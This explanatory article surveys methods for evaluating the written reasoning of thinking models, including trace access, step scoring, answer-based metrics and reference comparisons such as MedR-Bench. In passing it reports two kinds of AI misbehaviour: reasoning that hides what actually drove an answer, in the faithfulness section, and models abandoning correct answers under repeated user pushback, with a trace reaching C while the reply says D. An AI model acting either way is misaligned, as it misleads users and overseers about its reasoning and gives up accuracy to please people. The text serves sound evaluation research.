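# How the Reasoning Written by Thinking Language Models Is Evaluated: What the Methods Measure and What They Leave Out

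## What thinking models write and what can be scored

A thinking model, also called a large reasoning model, is a language model trained to write out extended reasoning before it gives a final answer. This practice grew out of chain-of-thought prompting, a 2022 technique in which ordinary language models did better on hard problems when they worked through them in steps. OpenAI and DeepSeek later trained o1 and DeepSeek-R1 to produce long reasoning, which includes hesitations, abandoned attempts and corrections. As of late 2026, such reasoning is standard in the leading commercial models, and users cannot switch it off in some of them, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

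Most benchmarks grade only the final answer. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that when developers announce progress in "reasoning", they usually base the claim on the share of final answers that match the answer key. But a model can reach a correct answer through a bad argument or none, so researchers increasingly try to score the reasoning itself. To do so, they have to decide which text to score, how to divide it up and what counts as a fault.

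### The parts of an output

The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides step-by-step reasoning into a query, a trace and an answer. The query is the question the model receives, plus any documents that come with it. The trace is the reasoning text the model produces before its final answer, which may appear in a marked box or a closing sentence. Thinking models usually add a visible explanation, a tidier account of the solution that is part of the reply to the user and may differ from the trace.

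A small problem shows how these parts can fail to match. A full 60-litre tank drains at 4 litres a minute. After how many minutes are 20 litres left? The reference answer, which a benchmark records as correct, is 10. A model might write any of these four traces.

| Trace | Reasoning | Answer reported |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 − 20 = 40. 40 / 4 = 10. | 10 |
| B | 60 − 20 = 50. 50 / 4 = 10. | 10 |
| C | 60 − 20 = 50. Wait, 40. 40 / 4 = 10. | 10 |
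| D | 60 − 20 = 40. 40 / 4 = 10. | 12 |

Trace B contains two errors that cancel. The subtraction should give 40, and 50 divided by 4 is 12.5. A benchmark that scores only answers gives full marks to A, B and C and none to D.

All four are examples of reasoning content, the text that a model wrote on one occasion. Reasoning ability is what the model can do across problems, including unfamiliar ones, and a single trace is weak evidence of it. Trace A has no errors, but a model that has seen thousands of tank problems could produce it without working the problem out. Nwadike and colleagues note that in school mathematics, a model that has seen three problems of a certain kind may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may complete a familiar pattern. Similarly, one subtraction error does not show that a model cannot subtract.

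Nwadike and colleagues nonetheless argue that evaluation should look at the content of a trace, and they start from its purpose. They describe reasoning as a search. From an input *x* the model moves through a series of states, *s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁) and so on, and it stops at the first state that passes a test of whether the goal is reached. Both the choice of the next step and the moment of stopping depend on what the search has found so far. A transformer, the network design behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass through the network cannot carry out a search of arbitrary length. Writing lets the model extend the search by recording a partial result, reading it back and continuing. In an idealised theoretical result that they cite, a transformer with *t*(*n*) written steps on an input of length *n* can simulate any Turing machine computation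 of *t*(*n*) steps. The result establishes that written text can carry a computation, but not whether it did so on any particular problem.

### Which text an evaluator can obtain

Outside evaluators cannot obtain the trace for most of the leading commercial models. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning of its models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer who calls the model through the company's programming interface (API) receives the answer, a count of the reasoning tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and, only on request, a summary of the reasoning. The API also provides the reasoning in encrypted form, which developers can send back to continue a conversation but cannot read.

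Anthropic's policy is similar. *Thinking*, its documentation page for current Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models return an empty thinking field unless the developer asks for a summary, which a different model writes. Developers can't reliably get around this by prompting Claude to set out its internal reasoning in the answer, because the API may refuse the request. Anthropic used to return the full thinking of Claude Sonnet 3.7, but switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models. Claude can also answer a simple question without thinking first, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, so a collection of its reasoning will lean towards harder questions.

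Google returns only the final output by default. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers Gemini 4 Argon, developers can switch on "thought summaries", though a summary may be empty when the model reasoned very little. The documentation for an older way of accessing the same family of models states that Google bills for the raw thoughts but the API returns only a summary of them.

By contrast, people who run open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network, can read everything the model generates. LightLLM's *Reasoning Parser*, part of the manual for a program that serves such models, shows that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 write their reasoning before the answer and close it with a tag. TechRepublic's *Simple Prompting Hack for OpenAI’s New Open-Weight Models* describes how OpenAI's gpt-oss models put the raw reasoning in a channel called "analysis" and the polished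 answer in one called "final". DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes an API that returns the chain of thought in a separate field from the answer. In one of its examples, a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou, and the trace records that the model needs to get tomorrow's date before it calls the weather tool. Armin Ronacher, writing about these formats in August 2026, found the traces of open-weight models long and confusing, and stressed that they are ordinary text like the answer.

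| Source of the output | Returned by default | The most an ordinary user can get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Answer and count of reasoning tokens | Summary |
| Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5) | Answer and empty thinking field | Summary by another model |
| Google (Gemini 4 Argon) | Answer | Summary, sometimes empty |
| DeepSeek (V4) | Answer and trace | Full trace |
| Open weights on the user's own machine | Answer and trace | Full trace |

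These differences limit what a score can mean. Suppose a provider's summarising model condenses trace C to "subtract 20 from 60 to get 40, then divide by 4". The evaluator would then see trace A, without the error or its repair. With trace B, the summariser might copy the 50 or correct it, and nobody outside the company could tell which. Anthropic maintains that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. That may well be true, but a wrong number that the model soon dropped is hardly a key idea, even though it may matter most to an evaluator. Token counts can't fill this gap, because they measure the amount of reasoning and not its quality. In a sample response that Anthropic prints, for example, 312 of 348 output tokens went on thinking.

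Outside researchers who study full traces therefore rely heavily on open-weight models, while those who study the leading commercial models have to use summaries or visible explanations. A finding about one kind of text may not hold for another, and a comparison that mixes them may reflect differences in what researchers can access. The medical benchmark MedR-Bench, discussed under comparison with reference reasoning, involves two of these kinds of text.

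### Cutting a trace into steps

Many methods score a trace step by step, so they need a way to decide where each step ends. The simplest rules split the text at every sentence or every blank line. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that a model's layout depends on its training data, so the same rule yields coarse steps for one model and fine steps for another. Some researchers use semantic role labelling, an older language-processing technique that identifies who did what to whom in a sentence, and split the text based on the results. Others prompt a language model to split it.

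How a trace is split into steps can change its score, even when the reasoning stays the same. Splitting trace C at each full stop gives three steps, of which the first is wrong and the other two are right. Averaging the step scores gives 0.67, and taking the lowest gives 0. If each step is instead a whole operation, the subtraction and its correction form one of two steps. An evaluator that judges each operation by its final result marks both steps as right, so the average and the lowest score are both 1.

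Step length has a similar effect. If each sentence is scored as a step, a trace with one false sentence among forty averages 97.5%. If the same trace is divided into four paragraphs and the evaluator fails the one with the false sentence, the average is 75%. Shorter steps also make localisation (naming the step where the first error occurs) more exact, but they are harder to judge alone. For example, "Wait, 40" means nothing without the sentence before it. When a study ranks models by their step scores, part of the gap between them may come from how they divide their text into paragraphs.

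Lee and Hockenmaier list three uses for step scores beyond grading: picking the best of several attempts at a problem, guiding a search while the model is still writing, and supplying the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the scores its outputs receive. When the scores are used as rewards, a quirk in how the reasoning is split into steps can affect how the trained model writes.

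### Four criteria, and faithfulness

Researchers have used a confusing range of terms for what makes a step good. *Hallucination*, for example, sometimes means any nonsensical statement and sometimes only a statement that the source material does not support. Lee and Hockenmaier sort the existing definitions into four criteria.

Groundedness is whether a step agrees with the information in the question or its sources. "The tank holds 80 litres" fails.

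A step is valid if it has no logical, factual or calculation errors, so "60 − 20 = 50" is invalid. In mathematics, validity usually means that the calculation or deduction is correct. For factual and commonsense questions, some evaluators require that a step follow from the earlier ones, while others require only that it not contradict them. "The tank is blue" meets the second requirement but not the first.

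A step is coherent if earlier steps have established what it relies on. A trace that opens with "40 / 4 = 10" is not coherent at that step, because no earlier step shows where the 40 comes from. The step is still valid, since the 40 follows from the question. Coherence is the most subjective of the four, as people disagree about what a writer may leave out. For example, two groups of annotators disagreed about whether it was necessary to state that a part of something is present in that thing.

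Utility is whether a step helps to reach the correct final answer. The step "4 litres a minute is 240 litres an hour" is true but does not help solve the problem. Utility is commonly defined in two ways. In the first, a step is useful if it belongs to a known correct solution. In the second, a step's utility is the chance of reaching the correct answer from that point on, which an evaluator can estimate by letting a model finish the problem many times and counting the successes. The second definition is easy to apply at scale because it needs no worked solution or human labels, but it does need the reference answer. An answer-blind evaluator, which does not see the reference answer, can at least in principle judge the other three criteria, for example by checking whether 60 − 20 is 50.

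The same false statement can be a different kind of error depending on its context. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of the false claim that Albert Einstein died in 1965. If the question gives the year as 1955, the claim is ungrounded. If earlier steps say that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, the claim is invalid, because 1879 plus 76 is 1955.

They also used published results to check whether evaluators that do well on one criterion do well on another. Performance on validity correlated closely with performance on coherence, and less closely with performance on utility (an R² of 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit). On commonsense questions, performance on groundedness and performance on validity were only weakly correlated. An evaluator that works well for one criterion therefore needs to be tested again before it is used for another.

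The literature uses "faithfulness" in two senses. The more common one is logical consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is the same as groundedness and validity. The sense that matters for thinking models is whether the trace reflects what actually led the model to its answer. Unlike the four criteria, which concern the text and its relation to the problem, faithfulness in this sense concerns the relation between the text and the process that produced the answer, so readers cannot judge it from the text alone. A model that had memorised this puzzle could write trace A, which meets all four criteria perfectly, after its answer was already fixed. Anthropic reported that earlier Claude models very often made decisions based on factors that their thinking did not mention. Researchers usually investigate faithfulness with experiments that alter the trace or the question, which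 are covered later.

### Sound reasoning and right answers

Three of the tank traces each fill one cell of a two-by-two table that sorts traces by whether the reasoning is good and whether the answer is correct. The fourth cell is for the ordinary failure, in which a mistake in the reasoning leads to a wrong answer.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | Trace A | Trace D |
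| **Unsound reasoning** | Trace B | 60 − 20 = 50, 50 / 4 = 12.5, reports 12.5 |

As a measure of reasoning, answer scoring wrongly passes B and wrongly fails D. Cases like B are common on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which human annotators marked the errors, where invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. One explanation is shortcut reasoning, in which the model guesses the answer directly from the question and the steps contribute little. Trace B may be an example, since 50 divided by 4 is not 10, but two careless errors would produce the same text.

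Trace D is sound until the model reports its answer. If the reported 12 counts as the last step, that step fails on coherence, because no earlier step supports the number. An evaluator that reads only the trace will find no fault.

Which row trace C belongs in depends on what is being judged. It contains a false statement, so a strict step scorer puts it with B. But its argument for the answer is as good as A's, because the final division uses the corrected 40 and not the 50. The errors in B are load-bearing, meaning that the argument for the final answer depends on them, and the error in C is not. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that existing metrics were built for simpler traces and tend to give low validity and utility scores to a wrong step that the model later corrects. This is a serious limitation for thinking models, because much of what they write consists of finding and correcting mistakes.

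## Scoring the final answer and inferring the reasoning

The usual score for final answers is exact-match accuracy, the share that match the reference answers. Because thinking models generate text partly at random, the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Evaluators often report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. They estimate it by running each problem *n* times, counting the correct attempts *c*, and averaging *c*/*n* over all problems.

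If traces A to D were four attempts by one model at the tank problem, its pass@1 on that problem would be 3/4. Three of the four traces also give a good argument for 10, if we overlook the slip that C corrects. The two counts match only because scoring the final answer wrongly passes B and wrongly fails D.

Scoring the final answer is the most common method because it takes little work and looks objective. A short program can compare the answer with an answer key, so nobody has to read the solution, and two evaluators who use the same program and key will get the same result. The program can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model may make millions of attempts, far more than people could read.

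The objectivity depends on the answer key and on the program that finds the answer in the model's reply. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, had errors in 42% of its problems. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) records that Epoch revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12 after a human review. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) report that their own matching program at first accepted a reply if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it. A reference answer of "D" matched the *d* in "drastic", and "5" matched "25". These false matches inflated the scores on two benchmarks. Their corrected program takes the last number in the reply unless a special marker precedes the answer. If a reply to the tank problem ends "After 10 minutes, 20 litres are left" without the marker, the program takes 20 as the answer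 and marks it wrong.

### When a right answer is evidence of sound reasoning

Even with a perfect key, a right answer supports a conclusion about the reasoning only if unsound reasoning seldom produces right answers. Let *s* be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, and assume that all of these reach the right answer. Let *g* be the share of unsound attempts that reach it anyway. The share of right answers that come from sound reasoning is then

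*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *g*).

If a model reasons soundly on 10% of a hard test and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, *g* is 0.25 and only 31% of its right answers come from sound reasoning. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If the model reasoned soundly on 10% of those problems and guessed on the rest, 99% of its right answers would come from sound reasoning.

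The best defence of answer scoring is that guessing hardly ever works on hard problems with open answers, and a shortcut that fits one problem should fail on others if the problems are varied enough. Benchmark designers also choose problems that are hard to guess. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) mentions their "guessproofness" constraints, but objects that mathematics has valued proof over assertion since Euclid. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) offers some support for the point about open answers. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models and in models without extended reasoning, wrong steps went unused more often on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, than on the AIME. The paper suggests this is because a model can write down a molecule incorrectly and still pick the right option from a short list.

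The defence works well against blind guessing but less well against shortcuts that reliably find right answers. For example, a model might be asked to find the largest constant *C* for which *a* + *b* ≥ *C*√(*ab*) holds for all positive *a* and *b*. Setting *a* = *b* = 1 gives 2 ≥ *C*, and 2 is the right answer. But the calculation shows only that *C* can't be larger than 2, not that the inequality holds with *C* = 2 for every other pair of positive numbers. Requiring an open-ended answer doesn't prevent this shortcut, and adding more symmetric inequalities wouldn't expose it, because it works on many of them. The missing proof may not matter to someone who only needs the constant.

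Answer scores also stop distinguishing between models once they all score 100%. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 100% on the answers of AIME 2026. On the benchmark's own proofs, their coverage over five runs was 18.1% and 4.5% respectively, a fourfold difference. These proofs are much harder than the AIME problems, so the lower scores do not mean that the models' AIME solutions were unsound.

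### Tests that look for patterns across answers

Some researchers still score answers but ask several related questions, because a pattern of answers can show what a single answer can't. One approach is to alter the problems. GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned school-mathematics problems into templates whose names and numbers could vary. In the tank problem, the capacity might become 75 litres and the rate 5 litres a minute, which changes the answer to 11. A model that had memorised "10" would fail, and the two errors in trace B would be unlikely to cancel again. A model that had memorised the method would still pass, and so would one that made a harmless slip every time.

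Abbasloo (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT*, challenges the model's answer instead of changing the problem. The procedure, SIEV, borrows three stages from Hegelian philosophy. A model first gives an answer with reasons (the thesis). A second copy of the model then argues for a different answer (the antithesis). The first copy reads that argument and gives a final answer (the synthesis).

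SIEV's main figure is the synthesis score, the accuracy of the final answers. Its dialectic score also rewards models for producing real opposition:

dialectic score = synthesis score × (0.7 + 0.3 × opposition rate),

where the opposition rate is the share of problems on which the thesis and antithesis give different answers. GPT-5-nano, for example, had a synthesis score of 84.4 on GSM8K, a set of school-mathematics problems. It offered a different answer only 15.5% of the time, so its dialectic score was 63.0.

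Abbasloo ran 21 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Every model became less accurate on both after the challenge. On GSM8K, o3 fell from 97.1 to 93.6, while GPT-5-chat fell from 96.4 to 56.2. Abbasloo takes such drops as a sign of fragile reasoning or the replay of familiar patterns.

A model may also give up a correct answer because it follows instructions closely. The prompts instruct the challenger to attack the answer "no matter what", even if it seems correct, and then instruct the first copy to "update your answer" in light of the criticism, which the model may interpret as a request for a new answer. GPT-5's synthesis score rose by 5.4 to 14 points when another model supplied the antithesis, so the result also depends on the challenger. SIEV measures whether a model keeps a correct answer under criticism, but not whether its argument for that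 answer is sound.

Şenol and colleagues combine several such measures in a framework of six scores, which they applied to seven models and 975 questions. Four of the scores depend on the answers:

- Correctness is exact-match accuracy.
- Consistency is the share of pairs among three attempts at a question that give the same answer.
- Robustness is the share of reworded questions that the model still gets right, counted only over questions it got right originally. The rewording includes replacing a word with a synonym, reordering clauses, and translating the question into French and back.
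- Efficiency combines correctness with brevity.

The answer-based scores carried much the same information. Across the 28 combinations of model and benchmark, correctness correlated at 0.93 with consistency, 0.92 with efficiency and 0.63 with robustness, partly because the formulas for efficiency and robustness both use correctness. The correlation between robustness and efficiency fell from 0.57 to −0.03 once the researchers controlled for correctness. They also tried seven ways of weighting the six scores, for uses such as medical triage and legal work, and six of the seven produced the same ranking of the models.

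The other two scores come from the written reasoning. Stability measures how similar the text is across attempts. Local logical coherence uses a small classifier to measure how rarely a sentence contradicts the one before it. Coherence had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.08), from which Şenol and colleagues conclude that it adds information that accuracy lacks, though a very noisy measure would also show no correlation. In earlier work they cite, scores from this type of classifier correlated at most 0.453 with human judgements. Phi-2, a small model with the lowest accuracy of the seven, had the highest coherence, and any one-sentence reply automatically gets full marks.

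The tank traces show what can go wrong. The two sentences of trace B agree with each other, so B would probably score 1. In trace C, the classifier might well treat "Wait, 40" as contradicting the sentence before it. C would then score 0.5 because it corrected its mistake.

### How often right answers come with flawed reasoning

To find out how often answer scoring accepts unsound reasoning, researchers have to read the reasoning or have a model read it. Their estimates range from about 1% to more than 90%, largely because different researchers count different things.

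The highest figures come from Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 olympiad-level test problems about inequalities. Each asks for the best constant, as in the example above, or for the relation between two expressions, so a program or model can check the answer. One LLM judge compares the answer with the key, and four others each look for a single fault:

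- drawing a general conclusion from a few example values;
- leaving a gap in the logic;
- using a rounded number where the argument needs an exact one;
- making a calculation error.

A solution counts as correct only if it passes all five judges. Grok 3 mini gave the right answer to 71.5% of the problems but passed all five judges on only 6.0%, so 92% of its right answers came with at least one fault. This drop of 65.5 percentage points was the largest in the study. Logical gaps were the most common problem. On average across the models, 85.0% of solutions failed because of them, while only 6.8% of solutions failed on calculation.

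These models dated from early 2025 or before, and some later ones did much better. On the February 2026 IneqMath leaderboard, where the newest models were from August 2025, GPT-5 scored 66.5% on answers and 47.0% overall. By the same calculation, 29% of its right answers had a fault in the reasoning. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b matched GPT-5 on answers but had half its overall score, 23.5%. Grok 4 had the highest answer score, 76.0%, but scored 8.0% overall, an even larger drop than Grok 3 mini's.

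The limit on output length affects these comparisons. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 7.0% on answers and 6.0% overall. With 30,000 tokens, it scored 68.0% and 43.5%. Its reasoning looks almost free of hidden flaws at the shorter limit only because it got so few answers right.

The judges agreed well with human labels on average, but the calculation judge matched those labels in only 71% of cases. For commercial models such as o1 and GPT-5, the judges could read only the visible explanation. A logical gap there may mean that the model never had an argument, or that it worked one out in the trace but omitted it from the reply.

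*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50–69% of the correct answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These were ordinary instruction-following models, prompted to write numbered steps. The study covered 10,734 traces on school mathematics, science questions and questions that require combining facts from several documents. Three LLM judges scored each step 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong. Advani counted a trace as flawed if its average score was below 0.8.

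In Advani's opening example, a model works out 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and reports 12. The answer is right, but 80 × 0.2 is 16, so a second error has cancelled the first, as in trace B. Traces with much milder errors can also fall below the threshold. One wrong step out of four gives an average of 0.75, which counts as flawed, while one out of five gives 0.8, which does not. Trace C would fail if each sentence were a step and pass if each step were a whole operation. Advani calls the reasoning in traces below the threshold "fundamentally flawed", but the score does not measure whether the answer depended on the error.

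In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) used a much narrower test. They removed the final answer from each trace and asked an evaluator which of the multiple-choice options the remaining text supported. They counted a mismatch if the text supported a different option from the model's final answer, or none. On factual questions in English, the six models had mismatches in 0.9–3.1% of all their answers, right or wrong. For nearly every model, the rate was higher in every other language, and it reached 13.3% for one model in Korean.

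This test checks whether the reasoning leads to the reported answer, not whether the reasoning is true. It would flag trace D but pass a trace that reached its answer logically from a false fact. The low rates also call for some caution because the automated evaluator agreed with the human consensus about which answer the reasoning supported in only 62.5% of the 24 cases used to compare them. The researchers first translated non-English traces into English, so translation errors may account for some of the difference between languages.

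| Study | Models and task | What counts as a flaw | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | Grok 3 mini, olympiad inequalities | Failing any of four step judges | 92% of right answers |
| IneqMath leaderboard | GPT-5, same problems | Same | 29% of right answers |
| Advani | Three small models, school mathematics, science and factual questions | Average step score below 0.8 | 50–69% of right answers |
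| Ovalle and colleagues | Six models, factual questions in English | Trace does not support the reported answer | 0.9–3.1% of all answers |

The strength of the model accounts for part of the spread. On the same problems and with the same judges, 29% of GPT-5's right answers had faulty reasoning, compared with 92% of Grok 3 mini's. The task matters too. In Advani's study, the average rate was 51.4% on science questions and 67.9% on questions that combine facts from several documents. An inequality problem needs an argument that covers infinitely many cases, so a model can find the right constant and still fall short of a proof in many ways. ProcessBench's figure of 51.8% likewise comes from olympiad-level problems.

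Perhaps the biggest difference is whether harmless errors count. In the formula above, *g* is close to zero for blind guesses, but close to 1 for an error that the model repairs or never uses. A definition that includes such errors will find many of them among right answers, but they give little reason to distrust those answers. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), 24 of 237 physics traces combined a right answer with a reasoning error, but the answer depended on the error in only two of them. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models flagged 0.99 defects per right-answer trace on AIME problems, but only 0.17 fatal ones. A rate of "right answers for the wrong reasons" therefore means little unless the study separates the errors that support the answer from those that don't.

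### Sound traces with wrong answers

Answer scoring can also give a failing score to a model whose reasoning was good, as it does with trace D, though this seems to be uncommon in ordinary use. Ovalle and colleagues found that when the thinking version of Qwen3-32B answered wrongly in English, the trace failed to support the reported answer in 3.4% of cases. Cases like trace D make up at most that share, since the figure also includes traces that supported a different wrong answer or no answer.

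The mismatch is much more common when a user keeps challenging the model. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models a question and then challenged the answer eight times without offering new evidence. The challenges included expressions of doubt, appeals to experts and suggestions of a wrong answer. In one case, Qwen3-32B had correctly said where tonsillar tissue is found, and the user asked, "Are you sure?" In its new trace, the model worked through the options and again chose the correct one, C, but it answered D in its reply.

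For questions that a model answered correctly at first, the researchers found the round in which it first gave a wrong answer. A separate LLM judge then read the trace from that round, without seeing the question or the reference answer, and identified the option the trace had reached. With thinking switched on, Qwen3-32B's trace still reached the right answer in 50.7% of these cases on a general-knowledge test and 50.0% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With thinking off, the figures were 12.8% and 14.6%. On GSM8K, where the answer is usually the last line of the calculation, the figure with thinking on was 32%, based on only 25 cases.

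Li and colleagues conclude that a separate reasoning channel creates the gap between trace and answer. But the percentages make the effect look larger than it is, because they are shares of the cases where the model gave in, and it gave in less often when thinking. On the general-knowledge test, it gave in on 12.0% of the questions it had first got right, compared with 30.1% without thinking. Multiplying the rates shows that on about 6% of those questions with thinking, and 4% without, the model had a right trace but a wrong answer when it first gave in. Thinking mainly prevented cases where the reasoning and the answer went wrong together.

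The judge checked only which answer the trace reached, so some of these traces may have contained bad steps. GPT-4o, used as a second judge, identified the same option as the first in 86 of 100 such cases, found no clear conclusion in 13 and disagreed in one. Li and colleagues also tried to repair the mismatches by having the model rewrite its answer to fit the trace's conclusion, but accuracy fell by 2.6 points on the general-knowledge test and 1.7 on MMLU-Pro. After repeated challenges, the traces contained both the right answer and the user's wrong suggestion, and the rewritten reply often adopted the wrong one.

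## Comparing a trace with reference reasoning

An evaluator can count how much of a worked solution appears in the trace, rather than checking only the answer. *MME-CoT* (2025), a benchmark of questions about images, explains that many of its questions are too hard for the scoring model to reasonably assess another model's solution without seeing a correct one.

### Key steps, recall and precision

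An annotator first reduces a correct solution to a list of key steps. The evaluator, usually a language model, then cuts the trace into steps and matches them with the list. Two figures summarise the result:

recall = key steps found in the trace / all key steps

precision = trace steps that match a key step / all trace steps

If trace A is the reference for the tank problem, the key steps are 60 − 20 = 40 and 40 / 4 = 10. Trace B contains neither, so its recall and precision are both 0. Trace D scores 1 on both measures, as long as the evaluator does not count the reported 12 as a step. If the evaluator accepts "Wait, 40" as the corrected subtraction, trace C covers both key steps and its recall is 1. Its precision is 2/3 because the slip matches neither key step.

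Researchers define precision differently. *VCR-Bench* (2025), which tests reasoning about videos, counts a step as incorrect if it does not match the reference. Other evaluators accept any true step, even if it is not in the reference.

Recall on its own favours long traces, since extra text can add matches but rarely removes them. *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.79 between the length of models' traces and their recall of doctors' reasons. This may be because stronger models write more, but a trace that named every possible disease would also score well on recall.

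An older form of the comparison turns both solutions into graphs. As Lee and Hockenmaier describe it, each step is an arrow between two entities, such as a person and a birthplace, or a number and the result of a calculation. Their four criteria then become simple checks:

- Groundedness: the question contains the entities that the step needs.
- Validity: the step gives the right relation between them.
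- Coherence: the arrows come in the right order.
- Utility: the arrow belongs to the reference chain.

In the tank problem, the reference arrows run from 60 and 20 to 40, and from 40 and 4 to 10. Trace B's first arrow goes to 50 instead. A program can check this exactly without using a language model. But Lee and Hockenmaier doubt that the approach extends to commonsense questions or to mathematics beyond arithmetic word problems, where solutions have no obvious graph.

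Text-similarity metrics work on any subject because they only measure how much two passages share words or meanings. But they are a poor guide to quality. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared five of these metrics with medical experts' scores and found correlations between −0.17 and 0.45. Most recent benchmarks therefore use a language model to compare the trace with the reference.

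### MedR-Bench

One of the most detailed examples is MedR-Bench, which Qiu, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025). They built it from case reports, articles in which doctors describe a particular patient's illness and treatment. They began with 3,817 reports published after July 2024, to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. They then used GPT-4o to filter these and rewrite them as 1,453 structured cases, 957 on diagnosis and 496 on treatment. Each case has a summary of the patient's details, the reasoning from the report's discussion section, and the diagnosis or treatment. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, covers MedR-Bench, so it is still current.

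The models had to recommend tests, make a diagnosis and plan a treatment. They made the diagnosis under three conditions: after one round of requesting tests, after up to five rounds, and with all the test results supplied from the start.

A system called the Reasoning Evaluator, which runs on GPT-4o, scores the reasoning in three stages:

1. It sorts each of the model's steps into one of four classes. A citation restates the patient's details, a repetition restates an earlier conclusion, a redundancy is irrelevant to the decision, and reasoning adds something that helps. Only steps in the last class count as effective.
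2. For each effective step, it writes search terms, retrieves the top three web pages and summarises them. It then judges whether the step agrees with that summary.
3. It cuts the reference reasoning into steps and looks for each one in the model's text.

Suppose the model wrote *N* steps and the reference has *M*. Let *e*ᵢ be 1 if the model's step *i* is effective and 0 otherwise. Let *c*ᵢ be 1 if the step is both effective and correct, and let *f*ⱼ be 1 if reference step *j* appears in the model's text. Then

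efficiency = Σ*e*ᵢ / *N*

factuality = Σ*c*ᵢ / Σ*e*ᵢ

completeness = Σ*f*ⱼ / *M*

Suppose a model writes ten steps. Eight are effective, so its efficiency is 80%. Seven of those eight are correct, so its factuality is 87.5%. If its text contains four of the five reference steps, its completeness is 80%.

Completeness is a form of recall. Qiu and colleagues liken factuality to precision, but factuality compares each step with medical web pages, not with the reference reasoning, so a sound step that the doctors never mentioned can still pass. Factuality measures little of a step's groundedness. In the formula for this stage, GPT-4o receives the step and the search summary but not the patient's record, so a medically sound step could pass even if it misstates the patient's test results. Factuality also excludes false steps that the first stage classed as redundant, which lower only the efficiency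 score.

The table shows the results, in per cent, for diagnosis with all test results supplied. The five models date from November 2024 to January 2025.

| Model and text scored | Correct diagnosis | Efficiency | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, visible explanation | 89.76 | 97.17 | 95.03 | 78.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1, trace | 89.76 | 89.73 | 96.31 | 90.79 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 86.83 | 95.89 | 98.23 | 83.28 |
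| QwQ-32B-Preview | 85.06 | 71.20 | 84.02 | 79.97 |
| Baichuan-M1 | 84.43 | 92.80 | 96.84 | 75.11 |
| o3-mini | 83.91 | 94.33 | 94.94 | 75.42 |

Factuality was above 94% for every model except QwQ. After only one round of tests, factuality fell to between 83% and 89% for those four models, and completeness fell to between 51% and 67% for all five. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models usually get their facts right but often omit critical steps.

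That second conclusion depends on which text the evaluator reads. Some of the models did not separate their thinking from their answer, and o3-mini's thinking was hidden. To get comparable text, the researchers asked each model to "summarize the reasoning step-by-step" in its reply. Their figures therefore show scores for DeepSeek-R1's visible explanation, while their tables also give separate scores for its trace.

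DeepSeek-R1's explanation missed about 22% of the reference steps, but its trace missed only 9%. More than half of the steps missing from the explanation were therefore in the trace, as one would expect since the prompt asked for a summary. The gap was similar in treatment planning, where completeness was 68.08% for the explanation and 80.48% for the trace. Scoring the trace instead of the explanation also moves DeepSeek-R1 from third to first place on completeness and from first to fourth on efficiency. The explanation's score may matter more to a doctor who sees only the reply, but a low score is weak evidence that the model overlooked something.

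High factuality did not guarantee a good decision. In treatment planning, every model scored above 94% on factuality, but no model had more than 30.65% of its plans judged correct. Some of the rejected plans may have been reasonable, because many diseases have several acceptable treatments and a human check found that GPT-4o judged the plans correctly in only 84% of sampled cases.

Four people also checked the Reasoning Evaluator on 100 samples for each of its three judgements. They agreed with it on 98% of samples for effectiveness, 99% for factuality and 90% for completeness. Because most steps are correct, high agreement on factuality is easy to reach. If 95% of the sampled steps were correct, an evaluator that passed everything would score 95%. The 10% error rate on completeness is more of a concern, since the models' default completeness scores in the table differ by at most about eight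 points. Random errors would largely cancel out over 957 cases, but the comparison would be biased if the evaluator tended to miss steps written in one model's style.

### Where the reference steps come from

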